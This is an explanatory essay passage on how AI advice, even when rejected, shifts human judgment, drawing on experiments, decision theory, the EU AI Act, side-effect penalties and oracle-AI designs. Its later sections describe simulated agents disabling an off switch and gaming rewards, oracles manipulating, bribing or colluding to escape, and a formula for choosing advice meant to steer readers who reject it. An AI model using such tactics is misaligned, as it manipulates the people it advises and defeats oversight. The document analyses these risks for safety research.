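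A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen a wrong AI rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among those who hadn't seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 for those who had seen a wrong rating and 80 for those who hadn't. About three-quarters of the people who saw the ratings first never accepted a wrong one, but the quarter who did could account for the whole difference. Again, judging a case before seeing the AI's rating made no significant difference to accuracy after people saw it.

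The design of the final screen may partly explain why, since it asked people to confirm or change the AI's rating even if they had already given their own. In the South Korean pension experiment, by contrast, people could see their original portfolio beside the AI's. Showing people their own answer as the starting point might protect it better, but neither study tested this.

Order can also matter when the AI only summarises information. In *First Impressions*, 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The researchers had rewritten the summaries to be clearly positive or negative. On a five-point scale, a summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Some of the drop in the summary's influence is sensible,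 because a summary of customer reviews offers little new information to someone who has just read some of them.

### What delay can cost

In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues' *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 people judged some of the pairs on their own first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI was right.

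Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow an AI less if they decide first, including when it is right. Part of that result comes from how the study made the comparison. When people decided first, they saw the AI's answer only if they disagreed with it, but when the answer was on screen from the start, they saw it for every pair, including those where they would have agreed anyway. Across all pairs, people refused correct advice slightly less often when they decided first (4.0% of decisions) than when they saw the answer from the start (5.6%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

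Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of a drawback. Participants could ask for the AI's answer but did so for only 27% of the pairs. On pairs where the AI was right, they did slightly worse than when its answer was always on screen.

Delaying the AI's advice may reduce accuracy more when the AI is better than the people it advises. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85% overall and doctors who first wrote down their own assessment scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, however, those who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group.

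Delay may not be the only reason for that gap. The doctors who first worked alone later pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. The doctors' answers may have influenced the AI's, which would have made the AI less useful as a second opinion.

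### Warning people about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) again used the task in which people classify invented tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. Some participants first read a warning that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or a more general one that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI got wrong.

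| Experiment | Warning | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | AI off, warned | AI off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | 20% are wrong | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 (online) | General | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 (online) | General | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The warnings reduced the bias people acquired but did not remove it. After the AI was turned off, warned participants had an error rate about 12 percentage points lower than unwarned participants, on average across the three experiments. That average difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference was not significant in every experiment. In the third experiment, people who never had AI help misjudged only 6% of these samples in the final phase.

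In the third experiment, warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly in how many errors they made in the final phase. Vicente and Matute stress that only unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who never had AI help, but this is weaker evidence that the warnings worked than a significant difference between the two groups would be. The warnings also made no detectable difference to how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias, while unwarned participants classified 66% that way.

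In the first two experiments, warned participants may have acquired less bias only because they had accepted fewer wrong recommendations. In the third, warned participants accepted wrong recommendations almost as often as unwarned ones, yet seemed to repeat fewer of the errors afterwards. If that result holds up, a warning can reduce the lasting effect of advice even when people follow it. None of the experiments included a separate analysis of participants who had rejected the recommendations.

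A lack of information about the AI doesn't fully explain why unwarned people followed it. By the end of the first experiment, they estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true rate of 17%. The warning may have helped mainly by making people check the AI's recommendations from the start. This could also explain why this warning worked better than the ones about biased autocomplete, since a one-sided argument is harder to check than the colour of some cells.

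The tissue task was too easy to show the possible harms of a warning. People made few errors without help, so they hardly needed the AI's correct recommendations. In a harder task, a warning could lead people to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Keeping the advice from the person who decides

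Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, an AI should then check for possible errors, and a third party should settle any disagreement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a similar procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without the person's answer.
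3. If they agree, that answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and her answer decides it.

Even when AI advice comes at a different time or with a warning, people still have to resist any influence it has on them. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this by hiding the AI's answer from both people.

Courts can do something similar when a judge has heard inadmissible evidence. She can let a colleague who hasn't heard it decide the case, as some judges in Wistrich and colleagues' experiments said they would want to do. The new judge won't have to try to ignore the evidence, as long as nobody tells her about it. In a hospital, a doctor who has read an AI's recommended dose could ask a colleague who hasn't seen it to choose the dose.

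But the court excludes the evidence from the decision, whereas the hybrid confirmation tree counts the AI's answer as a vote. The AI still affects the outcome, but its effect is easy to trace. A hospital could look up every case in which the AI's vote changed the result, which it can't do for a recommendation's effect on a doctor's thinking.

When there are only two possible answers, the procedure is a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only if needed. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. Then:

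accuracy = pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right about 86% of the time.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to 10 existing datasets, which contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. In all 10 datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the overall gain was 4.45 points.

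The two methods differ in how they resolve disagreements between the first person and the AI:

| How often the final answer was right | AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| Second person decides without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, about 57% of the advice they rejected was correct. Here too, a slight pull toward the rejected advice would have helped more often than not.

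The procedure keeps the AI from influencing people's judgment, but the AI's errors can still affect the decision. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time without knowing its answer, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice.

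The procedure also needs more staff. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases required a second person, while people who saw the AI's advice decided alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra person rather than from hiding the advice. A fairer test would also give people who saw the advice a second opinion whenever they disagreed with the AI. In an earlier paper from the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote among people alone and was up to 10 points more accurate.

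The procedure works poorly when people are much worse at the task than the AI. In one of the datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With those figures, the formula gives an accuracy of about 70%, well below the AI's accuracy alone. Berger and colleagues also compared the procedure with AI advice that came with explanations. The procedure was less accurate in three of 16 comparisons, and all three involved the hotel review task.

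Nobody in these datasets worked under the procedure, and real use could weaken the separation. A doctor whose hospital calls her in only to break ties would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, even if she didn't know which had said what. The datasets also involved choices between two answers. For a numerical answer such as a drug dose, a hospital would have to decide how close two numbers must be to count as agreement.

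### Whether the protection lasts

Researchers have tested changes in timing and warnings only within a single session. Vicente and Matute's online experiments took about 14 minutes, and participants judged samples alone immediately after the AI was turned off. Everett and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour. Over months of daily use, people might stop noticing a warning. If they have to record their own judgment first, they might become careless about it, knowing the AI's answer will follow.

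The evidence for the hybrid confirmation tree doesn't cover lasting effects either. In the colonoscopy datasets, doctors judged each case without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it, so the data can't show whether the AI's influence persisted. The tree also hides the AI's answer only for the current case. A radiologist who worked with the AI last year may still apply what she learned from it, even though the hospital would count her judgment as independent.

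## Information hazards and whether advice can be taken back

Hiding an AI's answer from a decision-maker makes sense only if seeing it could leave her worse off. Standard decision theory implies that it can't leave an ideal decision-maker worse off if the answer takes no resources to obtain, because she can always read it and then decide as if she hadn't.

### Why free information should never hurt

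The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains, Good showed that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931. The proof compares two expected values:

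deciding now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

learning first = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a way the world might be, e is something the person might learn, and U is how good the result would be. Suppose a dose of 40 is the best choice given what a doctor already knows. If she reads the evidence and gives 40 regardless, her expected result is the same as if she had never looked. She can also choose a better dose whenever the evidence supports one, so on average she can't do worse by reading it.

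Suppose 70% of patients need a low dose and 30% need a high one. A doctor without advice gives everyone the low dose and is right 70% of the time. If an AI is correct for 80% of the patients in each group, she can follow it and be right 80% of the time. If the AI is correct for only 60% of each group, most of the patients it recommends for a high dose actually need a low one, so she should ignore it and stay at 70%.

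David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. If one source of information is a copy of another with noise added, the original is at least as useful to every decision-maker, because anyone who has it could add the noise themselves. Having no information is the noisiest case, so any source is at least as useful as none.

These results depend on free disposal, the ability to ignore advice without being affected by it. The doctor with the weak AI stays at 70% accuracy only if she can do this. If the AI makes her switch in 15% of the cases where it recommends a high dose, her accuracy falls to 68.5%.

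Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the theorem is false as usually stated and examines what its proof assumes. One assumption is that reading the information does not change the consequences of each choice. This assumption fails for a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert, because jurors treat her more harshly than if no AI had been involved. Even a perfectly rational radiologist would face this harsher treatment.

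### What a leftover weight costs

Good's theorem concerns averages, so a single case of misleading advice doesn't contradict it. Showing that free disposal matters requires evidence that the remaining influence of rejected advice makes a person's *expected* result worse.

Suppose a doctor's own estimates are right on average and have an error variance of 100, so she typically misses by about 10. An AI's advice is wrong by d. She rejects it, but it keeps a weight of 0.15 in her final estimate:

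final error = 0.85 × own error + 0.15 × d

expected squared error = 0.85² × 100 + 0.15² × d² = 72.25 + 0.0225d²

Without the advice, her expected squared error would be 100.

| Error in the advice (d) | Expected squared error after rejecting it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72.25 |
| 10 | 74.5 |
| 20 | 81.25 |
| 35 | 99.8 |
| 50 | 128.5 |
| 80 | 216.25 |

The pull improves her estimate on average when the advice is wrong by less than about 35, and harms it above that. Even advice with twice her typical error helps, because moving 15% of the way toward it removes some of her own random error. The general break-even point is:

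d = own typical error × √((2 − w) ÷ w)

With a leftover weight of 0.05, the advice would have to be wrong by more than 62 to do harm, but an error of just over 17 would be enough if the weight were 0.5.

Suppose she knows in advance that the AI's errors average zero but are typically about 60. Her expected squared error is 153 if she reads the advice and 100 if she doesn't. She should therefore be willing to pay to avoid seeing it, which Good's ideal decision-maker would never do.

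Whether rejected advice is usually that bad depends on how well people judge what to reject. The pull of rejected advice is more likely to harm if they refuse mainly the worst recommendations, and more likely to help if they are usually wrong to refuse, as the ear doctors were. Squared error also counts an overdose and an underdose of the same size as equally bad, though one may be worse than the other for a patient with a weak heart.

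The calculation changes when many people read the same advice. Suppose 100 doctors make independent estimates and the hospital uses the average to set a standard dose. Their errors mostly cancel out, so the average has an expected squared error of only 1. If they all read and reject advice that is wrong by 10, each doctor's expected squared error still falls, from 100 to 74.5. But the hospital's rises from 1 to about 3, because the advice pulls every estimate in the same direction. Rejected advice makes the average worse if it is wrong by more than about 3.5, compared with 35 for a single doctor's estimate.

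### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people could ignore true information when it paid to do so. They asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from reports written at the start of that year. Two months later, other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings, then traded assets that would pay out the first group's average prediction.

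The actual earnings had no effect on the payout, so the traders should have ignored them. Their guesses and prices fell between the first group's prediction and the actual figure instead. Camerer and colleagues describe this with an equation that has the same form as weight of advice:

guess about the first group = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's prediction

An informed person who could freely disregard information would show no bias, or a w of 0. Another 32 students made similar guesses without trading and earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Some also learned the right answer after each guess, but this didn't reduce the bias. Trading cut the bias by about half, partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active.

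One company's earnings rose from $3.37 a share to $3.66, and its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the earlier figure by about 30 cents. That detail stood out to a trader who knew the outcome only because it explained the outcome, but the trader might think that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back. Selective accessibility would cause a similar problem with rejected advice, since a doctor may find evidence for a high dose more striking after an AI has recommended one.

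The traders had no reason to doubt the earnings figures, so they hadn't rejected anything. But a hospital might set a doctor a very similar task by asking what she would have prescribed if she had never seen the AI's dose. Like the traders, she has to reproduce the judgment of someone who knew less, in this case herself a few minutes earlier. If she has the same difficulty they did, her answer will lean toward the AI's dose, and the hospital can't recover her independent judgment just by asking for it.

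The curse of knowledge can benefit other people. Camerer and colleagues suggest that the seller of a faulty car may lower its price to reflect defects that the buyer can't see. The seller loses money by failing to exploit what she knows, but the market works better.

### Bostrom's types of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by how the information reaches people and by the kind of harm it does. His examples range from the genetic sequence of a deadly virus to the ending of a film.

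Most of his types involve people who believe the information and use it. A few could apply to advice that someone read and refused:

| Type of hazard | Possible example with rejected advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biasing: information triggers or worsens a bias | A dismissed dose still pulls a doctor's estimate | Strong for useless numbers in laboratories, weaker for doctors |
| Attention: information makes an idea more prominent | A writer spends her essay rebutting the AI's argument | Interviews and writing sessions, which don't isolate refusals |
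| Evocation: the way information is presented stirs up unwanted mental states | A vivid account still affects a judge who has excluded it | Judges struggled to ignore some facts, but nobody varied how vivid they were |
| Knowing too much: having information makes someone a target | A patient sues a radiologist who dismissed an alert | Experiments with jurors |
| Mindset: information changes someone's basic attitude | Repeated false alarms make a doctor more fearful | None for rejected advice |

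The closest match is the biasing hazard, which Bostrom illustrates with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. The number people saw was true information about the wheel, but it made their answers about Africa less accurate.

Bostrom's definition excludes false information, and therefore false advice, because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. In a footnote he also excludes the harm that commands do, and "give 80 millilitres" is closer to a command than to a statement of fact. The definition therefore leaves out much of what matters about rejected advice. A badly wrong dose from the AI isn't true information, and a slight pull toward a correct dose usually helps.

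One of Bostrom's examples offers a partial way around this. Bob believes everything in a certain scripture, which tells people to drink sea water. Truthfully telling him what it says may harm him, which Bostrom calls an ideological hazard. Similarly, "the AI recommended 80" is true even when 80 is the wrong dose. But Bob comes to harm because he trusts the scripture, so his case is more like accepted advice than rejected advice. Also, if every false statement counted as a true report that somebody made it, the word "true" would barely restrict the definition.

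The definition of an information hazard fits better when advice includes a one-sided selection of true facts. A biased writing tool could mislead readers this way even if each of its arguments is accurate. A reader may reject the tool's conclusion but still remember the facts that supported it, and never learn the ones it left out.

### What would have to be restored

An effect is reversible if people can restore the earlier state, or one as good, without giving up too much. For rejected advice, that state could be what the reader does, what she believes, or the records and institutions around her.

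Actions are the easiest to assess. A doctor who raises a dose from 40 to 46 can lower it again within the hour. But if a judge refuses a prosecutor's request for a longer sentence and still adds a few months because of it, nobody can return those months once the defendant has served them. Someone must also notice the influence in time to correct it, and an appeal court has little reason to look for it because the record shows only that the judge refused the request.

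A reader's beliefs are harder to restore, partly because that means returning her to what she would believe now if she had never read the advice, and nobody can observe that. Nobody can make her forget the advice on request either. But she may still be able to reach a judgment that is just as good.

Writing down her own dose beforehand would help, because she could go back to 40 even if 46 now felt right. That would undo the advice's effect on her decision but not on her beliefs. But she would have to be willing to use her original number, and people who judged criminal cases before seeing a wrong AI rating often changed their answers anyway.

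Records can spread the influence to people who never saw the advice. The next doctor on the ward reads 46 in the patient's chart and takes it as a colleague's independent judgment. Bostrom describes a related problem, the information cascade, using the example of drivers heading to a music festival who reach a junction with vandalized signs. Each driver has a two-thirds chance of guessing the right way. If the first two turn right, the third follows them even if her own guess is left, because two guesses outweigh one. Everyone behind her does the same, so the whole line has a one-in-nine chance of going the wrong way.

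Deleting the AI's recommendation from the chart wouldn't solve this. The 46 would remain, and later readers would no longer be able to tell that an AI might have influenced it. If the hospital trained its next AI on the doses doctors finally chose, the old system's influence would also pass into the new one.

### Whether measures of side effects count a changed reader

AI safety researchers have tried to define side effects precisely enough to penalise an AI for causing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the AI's ability to reach other possible states:

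penalty = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the AI could get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the AI is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and can be between 0 and 1 if getting there takes time. An AI that breaks a vase loses access to every state in which the vase is whole, and one that breaks a hundred vases loses access to many more states. A simpler measure, based only on whether the AI can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty in both cases.

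Whether this measure penalizes changing a reader depends on what the designer includes in a "state". Suppose each state records whether a doctor has read a message from the AI. Once she has read one, the AI can never again reach the half of the states in which she hasn't. The penalty is 0.5, whether the message was a single harmless sentence or an argument that changed her mind completely. If each state instead records only the dose she would choose, and the AI could bring her from 46 back to 40 by giving more advice, the penalty is close to zero. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but to apply this to advice, someone would first have to decide how much an uninfluenced judgment is worth.

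The choice of baseline also matters. In one of their small simulated worlds, some AIs that used the starting state as their baseline took sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry person from eating it. An advisory AI with the same kind of baseline might try to stop a colleague from changing the doctor's mind.

A more natural baseline is the world in which the AI did nothing, which is also the baseline used to define residual influence. But in another simulation, some AIs with this baseline earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break because it would have broken without them. An advisory AI could similarly correct a doctor's mistake and then gain by talking her back into it.

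Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. The penalty counts each action once, including its predicted later effects, and the changed world then becomes part of the baseline. For advice, this would remove the AI's reason to talk the doctor back into her mistake. The penalty would also give the AI no reason to correct a misleading impression it had already created.

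More seriously, the formula penalises only losses in the states the AI can reach. If a conversation made the doctor more willing to obey the AI, the AI could reach more states and would not be penalised. A simulation with an off switch suggests the same weakness. When the baseline was a world in which the AI did nothing, AIs penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising every change also discourages improvements.

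None of this is ready for use with real readers. Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure only in small grid worlds, using a perfect simulator to compute what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. An equivalent measure for advice would have to predict what each reader would think with and without each message.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take a broader approach. They compare the world in which someone turned the AI on with the one in which nobody did, using millions or billions of varied facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts, V:

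penalty = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

A strict version would stop the AI from giving useful advice, since even the news that it had done something might affect policy or the future of AI research. One of their solutions is to exempt the content of its message, O:

penalty = max |P(V | AI on, O) − P(V | AI off, O)|

The penalty now compares the AI's world with one in which a random system happened to send the same message. The doctor reads "80" and drifts to 46 in both worlds, so the penalty deliberately leaves out her changed judgment. Armstrong and Levinstein say explicitly that exempting the message doesn't make it safe. Another of their proposals exempts a later announcement that the advice worked, instead of the message. The penalty would then count the message's other effects on readers again, if the chosen facts were detailed enough to reveal them.

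They would excuse some large effects that nobody could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. That excuse doesn't cover the influence of rejected advice, because the average direction of that influence across many doctors is predictable, even though its effect on one doctor may be uncertain.

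*Low Impact Agency*, a 2023 review, concludes that researchers still face many theoretical and practical problems even in defining low impact.

### The power to override under EU law

The European Union's AI Act puts into law the idea that people can take back an AI's output. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

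Overriding or reversing an AI's output changes what happens to it. Disregarding the output is close to free disposal and depends on the reader's mind, so the law gives people a power that many may be unable to use fully. The warning about automation bias doesn't fill this gap, because it is about relying on the AI too much. A doctor could know all about automation bias, reject the AI's dose of 80, and still be influenced by it when prescribing 46.

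Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and *Article 113* now postpones the group of rules that includes Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

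### The case that advice is reversible enough

Advice may still be reversible enough for practical purposes. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that any action or inaction changes the future "subtly but irreversibly". Nobody can unread a textbook or unhear a colleague's opinion, and hospitals don't treat teaching as dangerous for that reason. Even when AI persuasion succeeded, its effect mostly faded within ten months. People can also hear the other side, and doing so led most of the military cadets who had changed their answer to change it again.

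Bostrom gives this view some support, although he is writing about true information. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance is also dangerous. When partial information causes the problem, he suggests that providing more may solve it. The calculation with a leftover weight of 0.15 also supports this view, since the advice's error had to be more than three times the doctor's typical error before the pull did harm.

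The fading of the advice's influence helps a doctor who reads one recommendation, can change the dose an hour later and has colleagues to consult. It helps much less when the decision comes minutes after the advice and has permanent effects, as a prison sentence does.

Contrary advice is also a poor way to reverse the effect of earlier advice. If the doctor has moved from 40 to 46 millilitres and gives new advice a weight of 0.15 too, an adviser would have to recommend 6 millilitres to bring her back to 40. A colleague who honestly recommends 40 would bring her only to 43, even if she weighed his opinion equally with her own. And a doctor who thinks she has already dismissed the AI's advice may see no reason to ask anyone else.

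The comparison with ordinary learning shows that restoring someone's exact earlier state is too strict a test, but an AI's influence may still be more harmful than a colleague's. A colleague's mistaken opinion reaches a few people, who also hear other opinions. A widely used AI can sway thousands of doctors in the same direction, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion may get one from somebody who has read the same recommendation. A hospital could guard against this by not showing the AI's advice to some doctors. Those doctors could give independent second opinions, and their judgments would provide a baseline for measuring how far everyone else's had shifted.

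## What this means for AI that only answers questions

Article 14 assumes that people can disregard an AI's output. Proposals to make very capable AI safe by restricting it to answering questions, as an "oracle", depend on the same assumption.

According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cautiously concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that oracles, which only answer questions, are probably safer than AI that is free to act. They also warned that an oracle might exploit its readers' psychological weaknesses. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke mention ways it could do this, including feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail. It could also give answers that subtly change the world until people release it.

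An AI that only answers questions could still use its answers to try to bribe or blackmail a reader, but this fails if the reader refuses. The evidence on rejected advice suggests that limiting an AI to answering questions has a further weakness, because an answer may influence even a reader who rejects it.

### Motive and effect

An oracle may have goals that it can advance by influencing its readers through its answers. Removing those goals doesn't remove its effect on readers, because its answers may influence them anyway. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, for example, a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates even though it had no goals.

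A motive could arise even in a system that its designers built only to be accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions and might make the world more predictable to do so. LessWrong's article describes a broader argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that every oracle will behave like an agent with goals. Only a few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so it needs some process for selecting them. That process in effect has the goal of finding correct beliefs, which more computing power would help it achieve. In the extreme case, the oracle might turn everything outside its box into computers. The argument is weak where it moves from selecting correct answers to acquiring better means of selecting them, because a pocket calculator also selects correct answers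 but doesn't acquire anything.

If an oracle did have a motive, rejected advice would become more dangerous. It could give advice that it expected people to reject, because of where the rejected advice would leave them. If a reader keeps a weight of w on advice she rejects, the advice needed to move her to a target is:

advice = her own estimate + (target − her own estimate) ÷ w

If a doctor would give 40 millilitres on her own and still gives the oracle's advice a weight of 0.15, an oracle aiming for a dose of 46 would recommend 80, and one aiming for 52 would recommend 120. The $10 million settlement demand may have worked on judges in a similar way. This tactic must have a limit, because people give less weight to advice that is very far from their own estimate. The argument also rests on arithmetic, since the experiments on rejected advice did not involve an AI that chose its advice this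 way.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that should be safe even if the oracle is extremely intelligent and wants to escape. One is the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question that an automatic system can check later, such as what a company's profit will be.
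2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody has seen yet.
3. With a small probability, a random event hides the answer from people permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, the automatic system waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.
5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

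One suitable reward is:

reward = −I × (actual value − answer)²

Here, I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the value it would expect if nobody read the answer. A manipulative answer earns it nothing, because the oracle shuts down before the answer could influence anyone.

The design works only if the oracle has no goals beyond the current question. In a discussion of *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the work, one reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message until someone reads it. Armstrong replied that designers define the oracle's reward, so they can in theory limit it to a single question. Another reader argued that if similar oracles reason alike, an oracle that sends such a message has some evidence that earlier ones did too, and that one of them has already escaped and will free the rest. Ending the reward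 early doesn't remove this incentive to send the message.

Erasing an oracle's answer also works only if people don't then ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second oracle's answer, which would defeat the purpose of hiding the first answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, it partly came true:

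profit = 0.7 × profit without a prediction + 0.6 × predicted profit

The network learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody read its predictions, but its predictions stayed wrong when people did read them. For example, it learned to predict 6 for a company that would have made 6 without a prediction, and the company then made 7.8. The only prediction that would have come true was 10.5.

The company's profit changed even though the oracle had no reason to change it. Similarly, a counterfactual oracle's estimate of 80 can still influence a doctor who reads it, rejects it and gives 46, because the oracle's design doesn't make the number easier to ignore.

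But erasures could help a hospital measure that effect. They hide the AI's answer from doctors at random, which creates the comparison group that most studies of rejected advice lack. If 1% of answers were hidden, 10,000 questions would produce about 100 decisions made without advice. The comparison would still include all doctors who saw an answer, not only those who rejected it.

The design suits only some medical questions. To reward the oracle for predicting whether a treatment will work, the hospital would have to give the treatment after an erasure and record what happened.

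### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets the oracle choose only from a list of answers that its designers wrote. None of these answers could plausibly lead to its escape. The shortest such list is "yes" and "no". The oracle picks an answer, people read it and act, and the oracle receives a reward once the outcome is known.

For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which company's shares will do best next week. If there are n companies and the one the oracle names turns out to rank r-th, a possible reward is:

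reward = (n − r) ÷ (n − 1)

Here people always read the answer, so the oracle can earn reward by changing the outcome. Suppose company A's shares would gain 10% and company B's 8%, but naming a company makes investors push its shares up by another 5 points. A wins by 15% to 8% if the oracle names A, and B wins by 13% to 10% if it names B. Either answer earns the full reward, so the oracle's answer determines the winner. If naming a company adds only one point, B still loses, and the oracle has to name A to earn the full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions like this second one, where the best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

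Investors who dismissed the oracle's pick would presumably move prices less than those who trusted it. Their remaining influence would matter only when two companies were nearly tied.

Limiting an AI to a short list of answers reduces persuasion much more than it reduces anchoring. The wheel of fortune anchored people even though it had only two possible outcomes and so carried no more information than a "yes" or "no". Yoon and Fong's random prices came from a list of only 100 and still changed what students would pay. But a short list excludes arguments and striking facts like those that influenced autocomplete users and judges.

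Designers could also limit anchoring by narrowing the range of answers the oracle can give. If the permitted doses run from 30 to 60 millilitres and the doctor's own dose is 40, a rejected answer with a weight of 0.15 in her final decision can raise her dose by at most 3 millilitres. But the oracle then can't recommend 80 millilitres for a patient who needs it.

Answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a question with 1,024 possible answers, which designers might split between two oracles that each choose from 32. If the oracles collude, their combined answer could be one that nobody would have put on a list of allowed answers. They also warn against rewarding one oracle over a series of answers, because it could plan the series to do what no single answer could. Nobody knows whether the effects of rejected advice accumulate in a similar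 way.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can come true because people believe it. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which LessWrong lists under oracle AI, is a story about this problem. The effect depends largely on whether readers accept the forecast.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. An oracle then publishes a forecast, p, of the chance of such a run, and customers give it a weight of w:

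chance of a run = 0.1 + 0.8wp

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. Setting the chance of a run equal to p gives:

p = 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8w)

If customers ignore the forecast (w = 0), the self-consistent forecast of a run is 10%. If they fully believe it (w = 1), the self-consistent forecast is 50%. That forecast is perfectly accurate, but publishing it makes a run five times as likely. If customers reject the forecast but still give it a weight of 0.15, the self-consistent forecast is about 11%.

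Rewarding an oracle for accuracy doesn't necessarily lead it to give the self-consistent forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast can't affect the event. It proves that for every strict rule of this kind, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes not self-consistent when the forecast does affect the event.

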